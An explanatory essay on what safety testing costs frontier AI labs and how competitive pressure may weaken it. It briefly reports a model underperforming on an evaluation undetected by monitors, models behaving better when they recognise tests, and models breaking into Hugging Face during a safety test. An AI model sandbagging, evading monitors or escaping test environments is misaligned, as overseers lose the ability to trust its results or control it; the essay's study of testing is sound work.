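# The cost of safety testing at frontier AI labs, and how labs could share it

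## What safety testing of frontier models involves and who does it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable. Before releasing a new model, they run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Some run automatically and finish quickly, while others need virologists or security researchers to work with the model at length. If a lab finds a problem, it has to fix it and test again.

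Suppose two labs finish models of similar ability in the same week. The first spends another month having outside biologists test its model, fixing the faults they find, and repeating the tests. The second runs a short set of automated tests and releases its model. During that month, the second lab gains new customers while the first pays for more testing. The delay also does little to protect the public, because a model about as capable, and perhaps about as dangerous, is already on sale.

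### What the tests measure

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body that several of the labs founded in 2023, published a shared vocabulary for these tests in December 2024. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* sorts them by method and by objective. The methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and controlled trials. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with standard scoring, usually automated, so that testers can compare one model with another or with last year's. In red-teaming, people (sometimes software) attack the model as a particular adversary would. In a controlled trial, testers split human participants into two groups, give one group the model, and compare how well each group does.

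A maximal capability evaluation, a type of dangerous-capability evaluation, measures the most help a model could give someone trying to cause grave harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Testers run it before the lab adds guardrails and may use any available means to draw out the model's abilities, including extra training. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers assume a specific attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model but lacks the computing power to retrain it much, rather than one with unlimited resources.

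Safeguard evaluations come later, once the safeguards are in place, and measure how much harmful help users can still get. Some look for a "jailbreak", a trick that defeats the safeguards in general. Others check one subject, such as whether the model still gives useful advice on making a new pathogen. The lab has to run these evaluations again whenever it changes the safeguards, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger product. A model that refused everything would pass easily, so labs also measure how it treats harmless requests. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection reports that its model Beam refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

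An uplift study is a controlled trial. One group might get a frontier model and the other only a web search, and both attempt steps of a laboratory protocol for synthesising a pathogen. The difference between the groups' results is an estimate of marginal risk, the danger that the model adds to what people could already do without it.

Labs also test alignment, meaning whether the model itself behaves as its developers and users intend. These tests now fill long chapters of the labs' reports, though the taxonomy has no separate heading for them. The concern is that a model might exceed its permissions, deceive its user or hide what it is doing, with no malicious person involved. A system card is the report that a lab publishes alongside a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which staff ran more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company and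 counted the flags for more serious misbehaviour. Astra received roughly half as many of these flags as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Alignment results are harder to trust than a score on a biology test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its alignment results. It also found that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could underperform on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. This matters for tests of dangerous capabilities too, because a low score means little if the model deliberately underperformed.

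### How deep a test goes

Few models need all of these tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sets out steps that take increasing effort. The first is to compare the new model with an older one that the lab judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the lab may stop there. Otherwise, testers look for bottlenecks, the skills that experts think an ordinary person lacks and would need to cause a catastrophe, and check whether the model supplies them. If testers can't find a bottleneck that the model leaves in place, they can simulate a large part of the attack from end to end, with novices attempting the steps with and without the model.

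A lab can reasonably stop testing early. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reserves the right to skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its view of the risk. Simple benchmark comparisons become unreliable close to a danger threshold, where, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, a small gain in score may correspond to a real step towards a dangerous ability. Light testing is therefore weak evidence of a lab's standards when its models are well behind the frontier, but a difference in testing between two labs with equally advanced models reflects a real difference in care.

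### One evaluation from start to finish

One test in Anthropic's September 2026 card begins with a threat model, an account of who might do what harm and how. In this threat model, which Anthropic labels CB-1, the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2024 brief, *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, urges labs to consult specialists from this stage onwards, because testers who misunderstand the risk will measure the wrong thing.

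The next step is to design the tasks. An attacker would need knowledge that few people outside virology have, such as how to work out why an experiment has failed. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, measures this knowledge with multiple-choice questions that include images. Such questions stop being useful if they reach a model's training data, which testers call contamination. To guard against this, SecureBio withholds some tasks in each of its evaluations from all outside parties and compares scores on those with scores on the rest. It also gives developers only summary results, so that they cannot train towards particular questions.

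The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. A model with its safeguards on may refuse the questions, and its score would then understate its ability. Anthropic therefore took several of its scores in this group of tests from an earlier "helpful-only" copy, without the safeguards that make the model decline harmful requests. Even that copy occasionally refused. The Frontier Model Forum also advises testers to try several phrasings, since a small change in a prompt can shift the score a great deal. A lab can go further and give the test copy extra training on the task being tested, but this costs more.

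Grading is easy here because software can mark multiple-choice answers and average the scores over repeated runs. Agreement is harder to reach when people do the grading. In the same round of testing, Anthropic asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much the model helped them develop a catastrophic scenario. Two chemistry experts rated its help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0.

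Interpreting the score also requires a human baseline. Experts averaged 0.221 on the virology test, and Anthropic treats any model that reaches that score as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than two and a half times the experts' average. Two earlier models, Mythos 5 and Opus 5, scored 0.59 and 0.55, but Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on an older version of the test software. Anthropic sees no meaningful difference in dangerous capability between the models, which seems right. But because all three score so far above the experts' average, the test can no longer rule out dangerous capability in a new model, and it gives little idea of how far the model's capability exceeds that level.

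As a result, testing relies more on slower studies with people. Anthropic and a partner, Frontier Design Group, had five teams of biologists and AI specialists spend 16 hours using the model to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The task was a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three had only general microbiologists, yet the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others. Anthropic concludes that the model largely closes the gap in expertise. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only five teams and none worked without the model, but it bears on the threat far more directly than a multiple-choice score does.

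Anthropic used these results to decide how to release the model. It judged that the model may cross the CB-1 threshold and treated it as though it had. It released the same model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has filters that block high-risk requests in biology and hacking, while Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser filters. Anthropic also concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace a rare specialist in designing a new weapon, which would be a more serious risk. It cited the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

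### From a test result to a safeguard

A safety framework, which is a lab's published policy on which test results require which safeguards, connected the score to the filters. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all published one by April 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum. In its framework, a lab names in advance the capabilities that would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards. Some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards for a model that reaches one of these capabilities, while others require the lab to add safeguards and reassess the remaining risk before deciding how to proceed.

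The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since replaced, allowed Anthropic to release a model if its abilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could release it only after putting stronger safeguards in place and completing a follow-up assessment.

More recently, OpenAI found that its model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. This means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards even for use by its own staff. The company encrypted saved copies of the model, used software to monitor all of the model's work, and paused internal jobs that did not yet comply. Such a result adds expenses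 beyond those of the testing itself, and a lab that doesn't test thoroughly enough to get one avoids them.

### Who tests, and who sets the depth

A lab's own staff do most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of the evaluations on its September models in-house. Third-party evaluators, such as SecureBio, are organisations outside the lab that can confirm its claims. The Frontier Model Forum notes that they also add independence and expertise that the lab lacks. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test some models too, and the European Commission has hired a consortium that includes SecureBio to supply it with evaluations.

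Most of this testing is voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) describes its own safety framework that way. Rules in California and the European Union do affect how labs assess serious risks, and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance policy for them. But as of late September 2026, no law required labs to have outsiders test their models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and the EU's AI Act only recommends it. The company that wants to release a model largely decides which tests to run and how far to push each one.

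Outside testers often have little time to evaluate a model before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days of testing before the release of Astra. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and received only four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside testers often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

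Customers cannot easily tell a thorough test from a shallow one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared how labs reported their chemical and biological tests of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These reports were among the most detailed at the time, and each contained useful details that the others left out. A lab that tests more thoroughly than its rivals may therefore struggle to get credit for it.

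This arrangement has led to claims that careful labs spend money and lose time in ways their rivals avoid, and that labs could correct this imbalance by sharing the cost of excellent tests. Careful labs may well carry the heavier burden, but sharing might help them little if most of that burden comes from waiting rather than from the tests themselves.

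## What thorough testing costs a lab

Testing has three costs for a lab. The building cost is the cost of creating an evaluation suite, meaning a set of tests with its tasks, grading method, human comparison data and software. A lab pays it once, however many models it tests with the suite. The running cost is the cost of applying the suite to one model, so the lab pays it again with every release. The delay cost is the profit and market position a lab loses when testing postpones a release.

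No frontier lab publishes what it spends on any of these. The available figures come from academics, outside testers and journalists, and many are for tests of general ability rather than danger. They give a rough idea of what it costs to build and run tests. Public figures on delay give only its length, and outsiders can't tell how much each day costs the lab.

### Building the tests

Experts' time probably accounts for much of the cost of building a test. A specialist has to write any virology question that can separate specialists from well-read amateurs, and other specialists have to check it. More specialists have to take the test to provide a human baseline. The Frontier Model Forum notes that setting the right difficulty also takes experts.

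Tests of hacking ability come closer to having a market price. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* gave an estimate from Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp. EquiStamp had received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws, known as zero-days. One can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. At that rate, the zero-days for a test that used 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, before any other work.

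Buying unpublished flaws protects the test against contamination, since the model may have read about any public flaw in training. A frontier lab suggested a cheaper option to Canal, which was to let the lab's own model look for new flaws on the open internet. But testers would not know in advance which flaws existed, so if the model found nothing, they could not tell whether it was weak or its targets were well defended. The model would also be probing other people's systems.

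A laboratory trial takes far more people. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Nobody knew whether a novice could use that knowledge to do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial that one of METR's researchers and the organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 to try to find out.

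The organisers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave each of them four hours of training in using AI models. They randomly assigned each person to work either with the internet alone or with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. Over eight weeks, without human guidance, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial took up to 1,224 person-weeks of participation, in addition to the laboratory, materials and staff.

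Even a trial of this size was inconclusive. About 5.2% of the group with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them, or roughly four and five people respectively. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The Frontier Model Forum asks for enough statistical power in such simulations. Where success is rare, that means recruiting many more people, so better evidence can cost several times as much as adequate evidence.

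Such a trial has both building and running costs. The organisers can reuse the tasks, safety procedures and grading rules, and perhaps some results from the internet-only group. But to learn how much a new model helps, they need new participants.

The software that runs automated tests also costs money to build. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) say in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software that cut the time to hours. They had also paid for a significant number of runs before they discovered that one of their test programs contained examples from the benchmark itself, which made that program's results worthless.

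A lab that wants informative results has to keep replacing its tests. Axios reports that many frontier models now score highly on routine cyber tests, so those tests no longer separate one model from another. The virology test on which Anthropic's recent models far outscored the experts has the same problem. Cisco, the networking company, built a new internal benchmark for its security models because it had no better way to measure them. Harder replacement tests tend to need scarcer experts or costlier materials.

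### Running the tests

Running an automated test suite on a finished model is cheap by comparison. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps using tools such as a web browser. The benchmarks covered coding, web browsing, science and customer service rather than safety, but tests of dangerous hacking ability work in much the same way. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each.

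The price varied widely between benchmarks. A science benchmark averaged $13 per evaluation, while one for web browsing averaged more than $450. The team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on the web benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The software used with the model also affected the price. On the web benchmark, one combination of model and software cost $171 and another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

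A later analysis, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), used eight of these benchmarks and put the median cost of running one agent on all of them at roughly $800. A thorough safety test would cost more, because testers give the model several tries at each task. In one set of tests covered by the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), testers gave the model 12 attempts at each hacking exercise and combined 32 of its answers to each multiple-choice biology question.

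A careful lab would also test the model before and after adding safeguards, though companies rarely do both, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025). Running that $800 set of tests 12 times on each version would cost about $19,000, still less than the price of a single zero-day.

The most advanced models are becoming more expensive to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running models on three benchmarks in science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold each year. But the cost of running the best model available at the time rose 3- to 18-fold each year, because newer models are larger and generate much more text as they reason.

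These two trends are compatible. If the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computation, testing the best model costs ten times as much as before. Some models already cost thousands of dollars to run on the software engineering benchmark, and OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on the ARC-AGI puzzle test. A frontier lab has to test its newest model, so it pays the rising price and benefits little from the falling one.

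Gundlach and colleagues used the prices that providers charge their customers. A lab that runs its own model doesn't pay the provider's profit margin, but it can't use the same chips for other work during the tests. Outsiders probably find testing harder to afford. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the cost can strain small academic groups, and Axios reports that larger cyber tests are becoming too expensive to run.

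Outside testers also have limited access to models, which more funding for testers doesn't fix. They often share a single connection to an unreleased model, Axios reports, and the lab caps how much they can use it. They soon reach the cap and cannot run a large evaluation in the time they have. A lab could lift this limit at modest expense by giving each tester more capacity.

Tests that depend on people also have a recurring labour cost. To repeat its crop-defence exercise on a new model, Anthropic would again need 16 hours from each of five teams. Biologists' time probably won't get cheaper, though computing may.

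### Why a better test costs more

One improvement that can raise all three costs is task-specific fine-tuning, in which testers train a copy of the model further on one kind of dangerous task. Without it, a lab may measure only what the model does by default and miss what a determined attacker could get from it.

Testers first have to assemble specialised material, in virology for example, and turn it into training examples. They can reuse much of it for later models, so this is largely a building cost. They then have to train a copy of each new model and repeat the tests on that copy, and these are running costs. If this work happens at the end of development, it also delays the release.

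People familiar with such tests described the costs as hefty in an April 2025 Financial Times report, which Goldbach (2025) reproduces in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. They listed outside experts, purpose-made data sets, the lab's own engineers and computing power, but gave no figures. OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models, but according to the report it had done so only in a limited way, by fine-tuning an older, less capable model instead of its most advanced ones. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that it was confident in its methods.

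Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, examined the labs' public reports in his 2025 post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He found that only OpenAI had committed to testing task-specific versions of its models, and that the evidence it had followed through was limited. Adler thinks all the leading companies should do this testing, because otherwise they underestimate the risks their models could pose. He argues that companies that can't or won't do it could still make many smaller improvements.

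A commenter on the post recalled helping to start this kind of testing in 2022. Colleagues agreed then that fine-tuning would eventually become part of it and settled for weaker methods in the meantime. Almost three years later, fine-tuning was still not the norm. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison also found no task-specific fine-tuning in the system cards it covers, including OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, though it did find tests on helpful-only copies. These reviews rely on what labs publish, so they could miss unpublished work.

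OpenAI did run such tests in August 2025 on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Before releasing it, OpenAI acted as an attacker might, training copies to stop refusing dangerous requests and training them further in biology and hacking. Even then, the model did not reach the "High" capability level in OpenAI's safety framework, according to a summary by Blockchain News.

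METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, so METR paid particular attention to the fourth, ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can spot errors in laboratory procedures. On METR's advice, OpenAI added training data similar to that test, which it made by having o3 insert mistakes into procedures. This was presumably far cheaper than paying biologists to write the data. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had also overstated performance, so OpenAI corrected the test and ran all the models again.

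OpenAI told the reviewers that a recommendation was in scope only if it could be carried out within 14 business days using obtainable data, which ruled out anything like an eight-week laboratory trial. METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them, while METR's own table shows eight. By METR's count, OpenAI acted on five of the seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities but only two of the six for additional tests. Even so, METR believed that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of its most urgent points.

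OpenAI had a stronger reason to test this way than labs usually do, because anyone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b after its release. A lab that keeps its model on its own servers can restrict outsiders' ability to retrain it, and might reasonably decide to spend its money on other tests. That choice is harder to justify if someone might steal the model, or if the lab itself specialises it for work in biology or security. Adler points out that companies sometimes have such specialised versions internally and do not appear to test them.

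### Waiting to release

Reported testing times have fallen sharply. People familiar with OpenAI's process told the Financial Times that testers had six months with GPT-4 before its 2023 launch, while some testers had less than a week with o3 in April 2025. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. SecureBio's four business days with Astra fit the same pattern.

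Testing for fewer days does not always make the test worse. OpenAI attributed its shorter schedule partly to automation, which is plausible because Kapoor and colleagues cut evaluations that could have taken weeks to hours by running tests on hundreds of virtual machines at once. Labs can often shorten testing this way by spending more on building their testing systems.

Automation helps least with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. Testers with less than a week would have been unlikely to find them. Human trials are also hard to shorten, since a participant cannot do eight weeks of laboratory work in four days.

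Delay could easily be the largest cost. Suppose each day of delay costs a lab $1 million in profit. A two-week delay would then cost $14 million, enough to buy at least 140 zero-days at the prices Canal quoted. The real figure depends on how much the new model would earn and what rivals release in the meantime, and could be far lower for a minor update.

### When testing can run earlier

Testing delays a release only by the days it adds to the schedule. If a lab needs two weeks to prepare its product anyway, two weeks of testing alongside that work cause no delay, while three weeks of testing delay the release by one week. How much a lab loses to delay therefore depends on when it starts testing as well as on how much it tests.

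While a lab is still training a model, it can do nearly all the work of building its tests, including writing the questions, collecting the experts' scores and buying zero-days. It can also prepare the data for task-specific fine-tuning and run dangerous-capability evaluations on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

Some tests have to come late, because a lab cannot test its final safeguards until it has built them, or retest a fault until it has repaired it. Early results can also go out of date. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run safety tests on checkpoints that it later updated, which a former member of its technical staff called bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. The safest compromise is probably to run the long tests early and repeat a shorter set on the final version, although this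 adds some test runs.

Labs also have a safety reason to start testing early. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger the customer, such as cars and toys. A powerful AI model can do harm before it has any customers. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals its developers did not intend during internal use. METR therefore wants labs to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast the capabilities of future models. It still considers tests before release necessary.

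This argument grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, said that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm, because a capable model with bad aims could act during training or internal testing. The incident also raises the cost of testing, since labs need better-sealed test environments and closer monitoring.

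Early testing moves some of the delay to an earlier stage instead of removing it. A lab that finds a serious danger during training may have to restrict its own staff's use of the model, as OpenAI did when it paused internal jobs on Astra. That slows the lab's research but gives it more time to build safeguards before the planned release date, which reduces the pressure to either release late or test less thoroughly.

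The table shows which type of cost each item is. It gives no price for an item if the public figures cover only time or effort, or if there are no public figures.

| Item | Type of cost | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-written tasks and human comparison scores | Building | No lab publishes its spending |
| One unpublished software flaw | Building | $50,000 to $100,000 (Axios, July 2026) |
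| Setting up one benchmark | Building | Up to a person-week without shared software (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Building for the tasks and procedures; running for the participants | 153 people over eight weeks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) |
| Data for task-specific fine-tuning | Building | No lab publishes its spending |
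| Fine-tuning and testing a copy of each model | Running | No lab publishes its spending |
| One agent on eight general benchmarks | Running | Median of about $800 (*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, 2026) |
| Running the best available model on a benchmark | Running | Rising 3 to 18 times a year (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) |
| Repeating tests after a repair | Running, and delay if it holds up the release | No lab publishes its spending |
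| Time for testers before release | Delay, if it holds up the release | Six months for GPT-4; under a week for some o3 testers (Financial Times, in Goldbach, 2025) |
| Profit and position lost by waiting | Delay | No lab publishes an estimate |

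## How the cost becomes a competitive disadvantage

A lab that tests its model thoroughly pays for all of the testing but receives only part of the benefit. If a test leads the lab to stop its model from helping someone make a pathogen, most of the people this protects are not the lab's customers. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction a negative externality. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing such harm, because prevention saves them only what the harm would have cost them in lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

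Lawsuits can make a company pay for more of the harm it causes, but only up to a point. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) note in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the damage from an AI system could be too large for a company or its insurer to cover, or too diffuse for anyone to hold one company responsible. If a $50 billion claim would bankrupt a lab, the lab has no further financial reason to avoid a $500 billion one.

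A lab with no competitors would have this problem too, but competition makes it worse. A lab that has the market to itself can wait a month and still make many of the same sales later, while a lab with close rivals loses some of them. An opinion piece, Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, argues that a company whose competitors skip safety steps and reach the market first faces pressure to do the same. Two academic papers spell out the conditions that determine whether it does.

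### Why labs might race

Askell and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, describe the pressure as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. To them, cooperating means keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level, and a lab that does so can still compete hard on everything else. If one lab cuts its testing to release sooner, its rivals expect to finish further behind, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. If all the labs cut by the same amount, they end up in much the same order as before, but with riskier models.

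This argument assumes that releasing early brings some advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not, because a later entrant can use the leader's research, learn more about the market and wait for clearer regulation. They cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of going first, and they present their own analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. They also assume that a lab could otherwise use the money and time it spends on safety to move faster. They mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, although they believe people have other motives, which usually favour more care.

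Labs that keep releasing new models can race indefinitely to stay ahead of one another, and the pressure is greatest when the leading labs are close together.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive for them. If so, competition is most likely to weaken testing in industries where harming people costs a company little.

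*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and any disaster at 0, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is small, the teams are close in ability, and a small cut in safety can determine who wins.

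Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. Against this, it adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

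s = μ/(e × n)

If this is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the two teams mind losing only half as much, they choose complete safety.

The teams become less safe when they know more about one another. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. In the two-team example, this raises the chance of disaster from 50% to about 67%. AI labs publish benchmark scores for their models, so they are probably closer to this case than to one in which teams know nothing about one another.

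In this model, the teams cut safety even though a disaster would wipe out everything they value. Making a lab bear the harm it causes may therefore not be enough to stop it from cutting safety, if it minds losing to a rival nearly as much as it minds a disaster.

The percentages are not forecasts for today's labs. The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which cutting safety always makes a team faster. Commercial labs release models repeatedly, several of them sell at once, and customers can switch back, so losing a month to a rival is much less serious than losing a one-time race. A model for commercial labs has to estimate how much a lab loses from a month's delay, and how that loss changes if the rival waits too.

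### An invented example with two labs

The figures in this example are invented. They show, in millions of dollars, what each lab gains or loses compared with both labs skipping thorough testing. Testing saves a lab 40 in losses it would otherwise suffer itself, such as legal claims and lost customers. The tests cost 10. They also delay the release by 30 days, which costs the lab 60 if its rival skips testing and releases at once, but only 9 if both labs wait.

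If both labs test, each gains 40 − 10 − 9 = 21. If only one tests, it gets 40 − 10 − 60 = −30. A lab that skips testing while its rival tests gains G, which comes mostly from the customers it wins in those 30 days. In the table, Lab A's result comes first.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 21, 21 | −30, G |
| Lab A skips | G, −30 | 0, 0 |

A rival that does not wait adds 51 to the cost of delay, about five times what the tests themselves cost.

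Suppose G is 40. If Lab B tests, Lab A gets 40 by skipping and 21 by testing. If Lab B skips, Lab A gets 0 by skipping and −30 by testing. Lab A does better by skipping either way, and so does Lab B. Both therefore skip and get 0, although each would get 21 if both tested. Any G above 21 leads to the same result, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose G is 11. If Lab A is sure that Lab B will test, it does better by testing too, since it gets 21 instead of 11. It skips only if it fears that Lab B will skip. Any G below 21 makes this an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. The labs can settle into both testing or both skipping, and neither would gain by switching alone.

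How sure does a lab have to be? Let p be the probability that its rival tests. Testing is the better choice when

21p − 30(1 − p) > G × p

which means that p must be greater than 30/(51 − G). With G at 11, the lab has to be more than 75% sure. The requirement approaches 100% as G approaches 21, and above that no amount of confidence is enough.

Askell and colleagues make the same comparison in general terms and derive five factors that favour cooperation. In this example, a lab is more likely to test if it:

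- is more confident that its rival will test (a higher p)
- gains more when both test (more than 21)
- loses less by testing alone (a smaller loss than 30)
- gains less by skipping alone (a lower G)
- does worse when both skip (less than 0).

The two games call for different remedies. In an assurance game, the labs may need only good evidence that their rivals are testing, which outside testers could supply. In a prisoner's dilemma, that evidence would not help, because a lab that knew its rival was testing would still gain by skipping. Somebody has to change the payoffs by making testing cheaper or skipping it more expensive. According to Askell and colleagues, any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but the reverse is not true.

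Outsiders cannot tell which game the real labs are playing, because labs do not publish the sales data needed to tell. In this example, G would be 60 if everything a waiting lab lost to delay went to its rival. G would exceed 21 if the rival captured more than 35% of that loss, which seems quite possible when two models are close substitutes. But some customers would wait for the model they preferred, others would choose a third company, and the lab that skipped testing might lose business if people found out.

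Repeated releases make cooperation easier. With G at 40, a lab that skips testing once gains an extra 19. If its rival then stops testing too, both lose the 21 they would have gained on each later release, so one such release cancels the advantage. Askell and colleagues think that one-off games therefore tend to make the problem look worse than it is. But a rival can only retaliate if it notices, and shallow testing is hard to see from outside. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, and that a company can unintentionally underinvest in safety.

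Cooperation is harder with more labs. Suppose a lab has four rivals, each 90% likely to test, independently of the others. The chance that all four test is about 66%. If a single early release causes the full loss from delay, that is below the 75% confidence the lab needs when G is 11.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two leading labs have written policies that take their rivals' behaviour into account. If another developer releases a model with highly dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's,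 and share information to back up that claim.

OpenAI's stated reason for the clause is that safeguards on its own model prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. This argument has some force, since an attacker could use the other model, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep up with its competitors. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* pointed out that the new framework came shortly after reports of shorter safety reviews.

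The requirement to stay ahead of the other developer limits how far the clause could lower standards. If two labs both followed it, neither could let its safeguards fall below the other's, so they could not lower each other's standards. A third lab with weak safeguards could still give both of them grounds to relax theirs, as long as they kept them slightly stronger than the third lab's.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from February 2026, attributes its new approach to a collective action problem. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keeping the risks from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new version argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

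Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix covers three situations involving competitors, two of which apply only to models powerful enough to automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead with such a model, it will delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
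- If all competitors at that level can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

This looks like a strategy for an assurance game. Anthropic commits to waiting when waiting should put it at relatively little disadvantage, because no rival is close or because all its rivals are being careful. If only one competitor has improved, Anthropic offers to do more work but not to wait. That fits the view that delay is the part of caution that most hurts a lab's competitive position.

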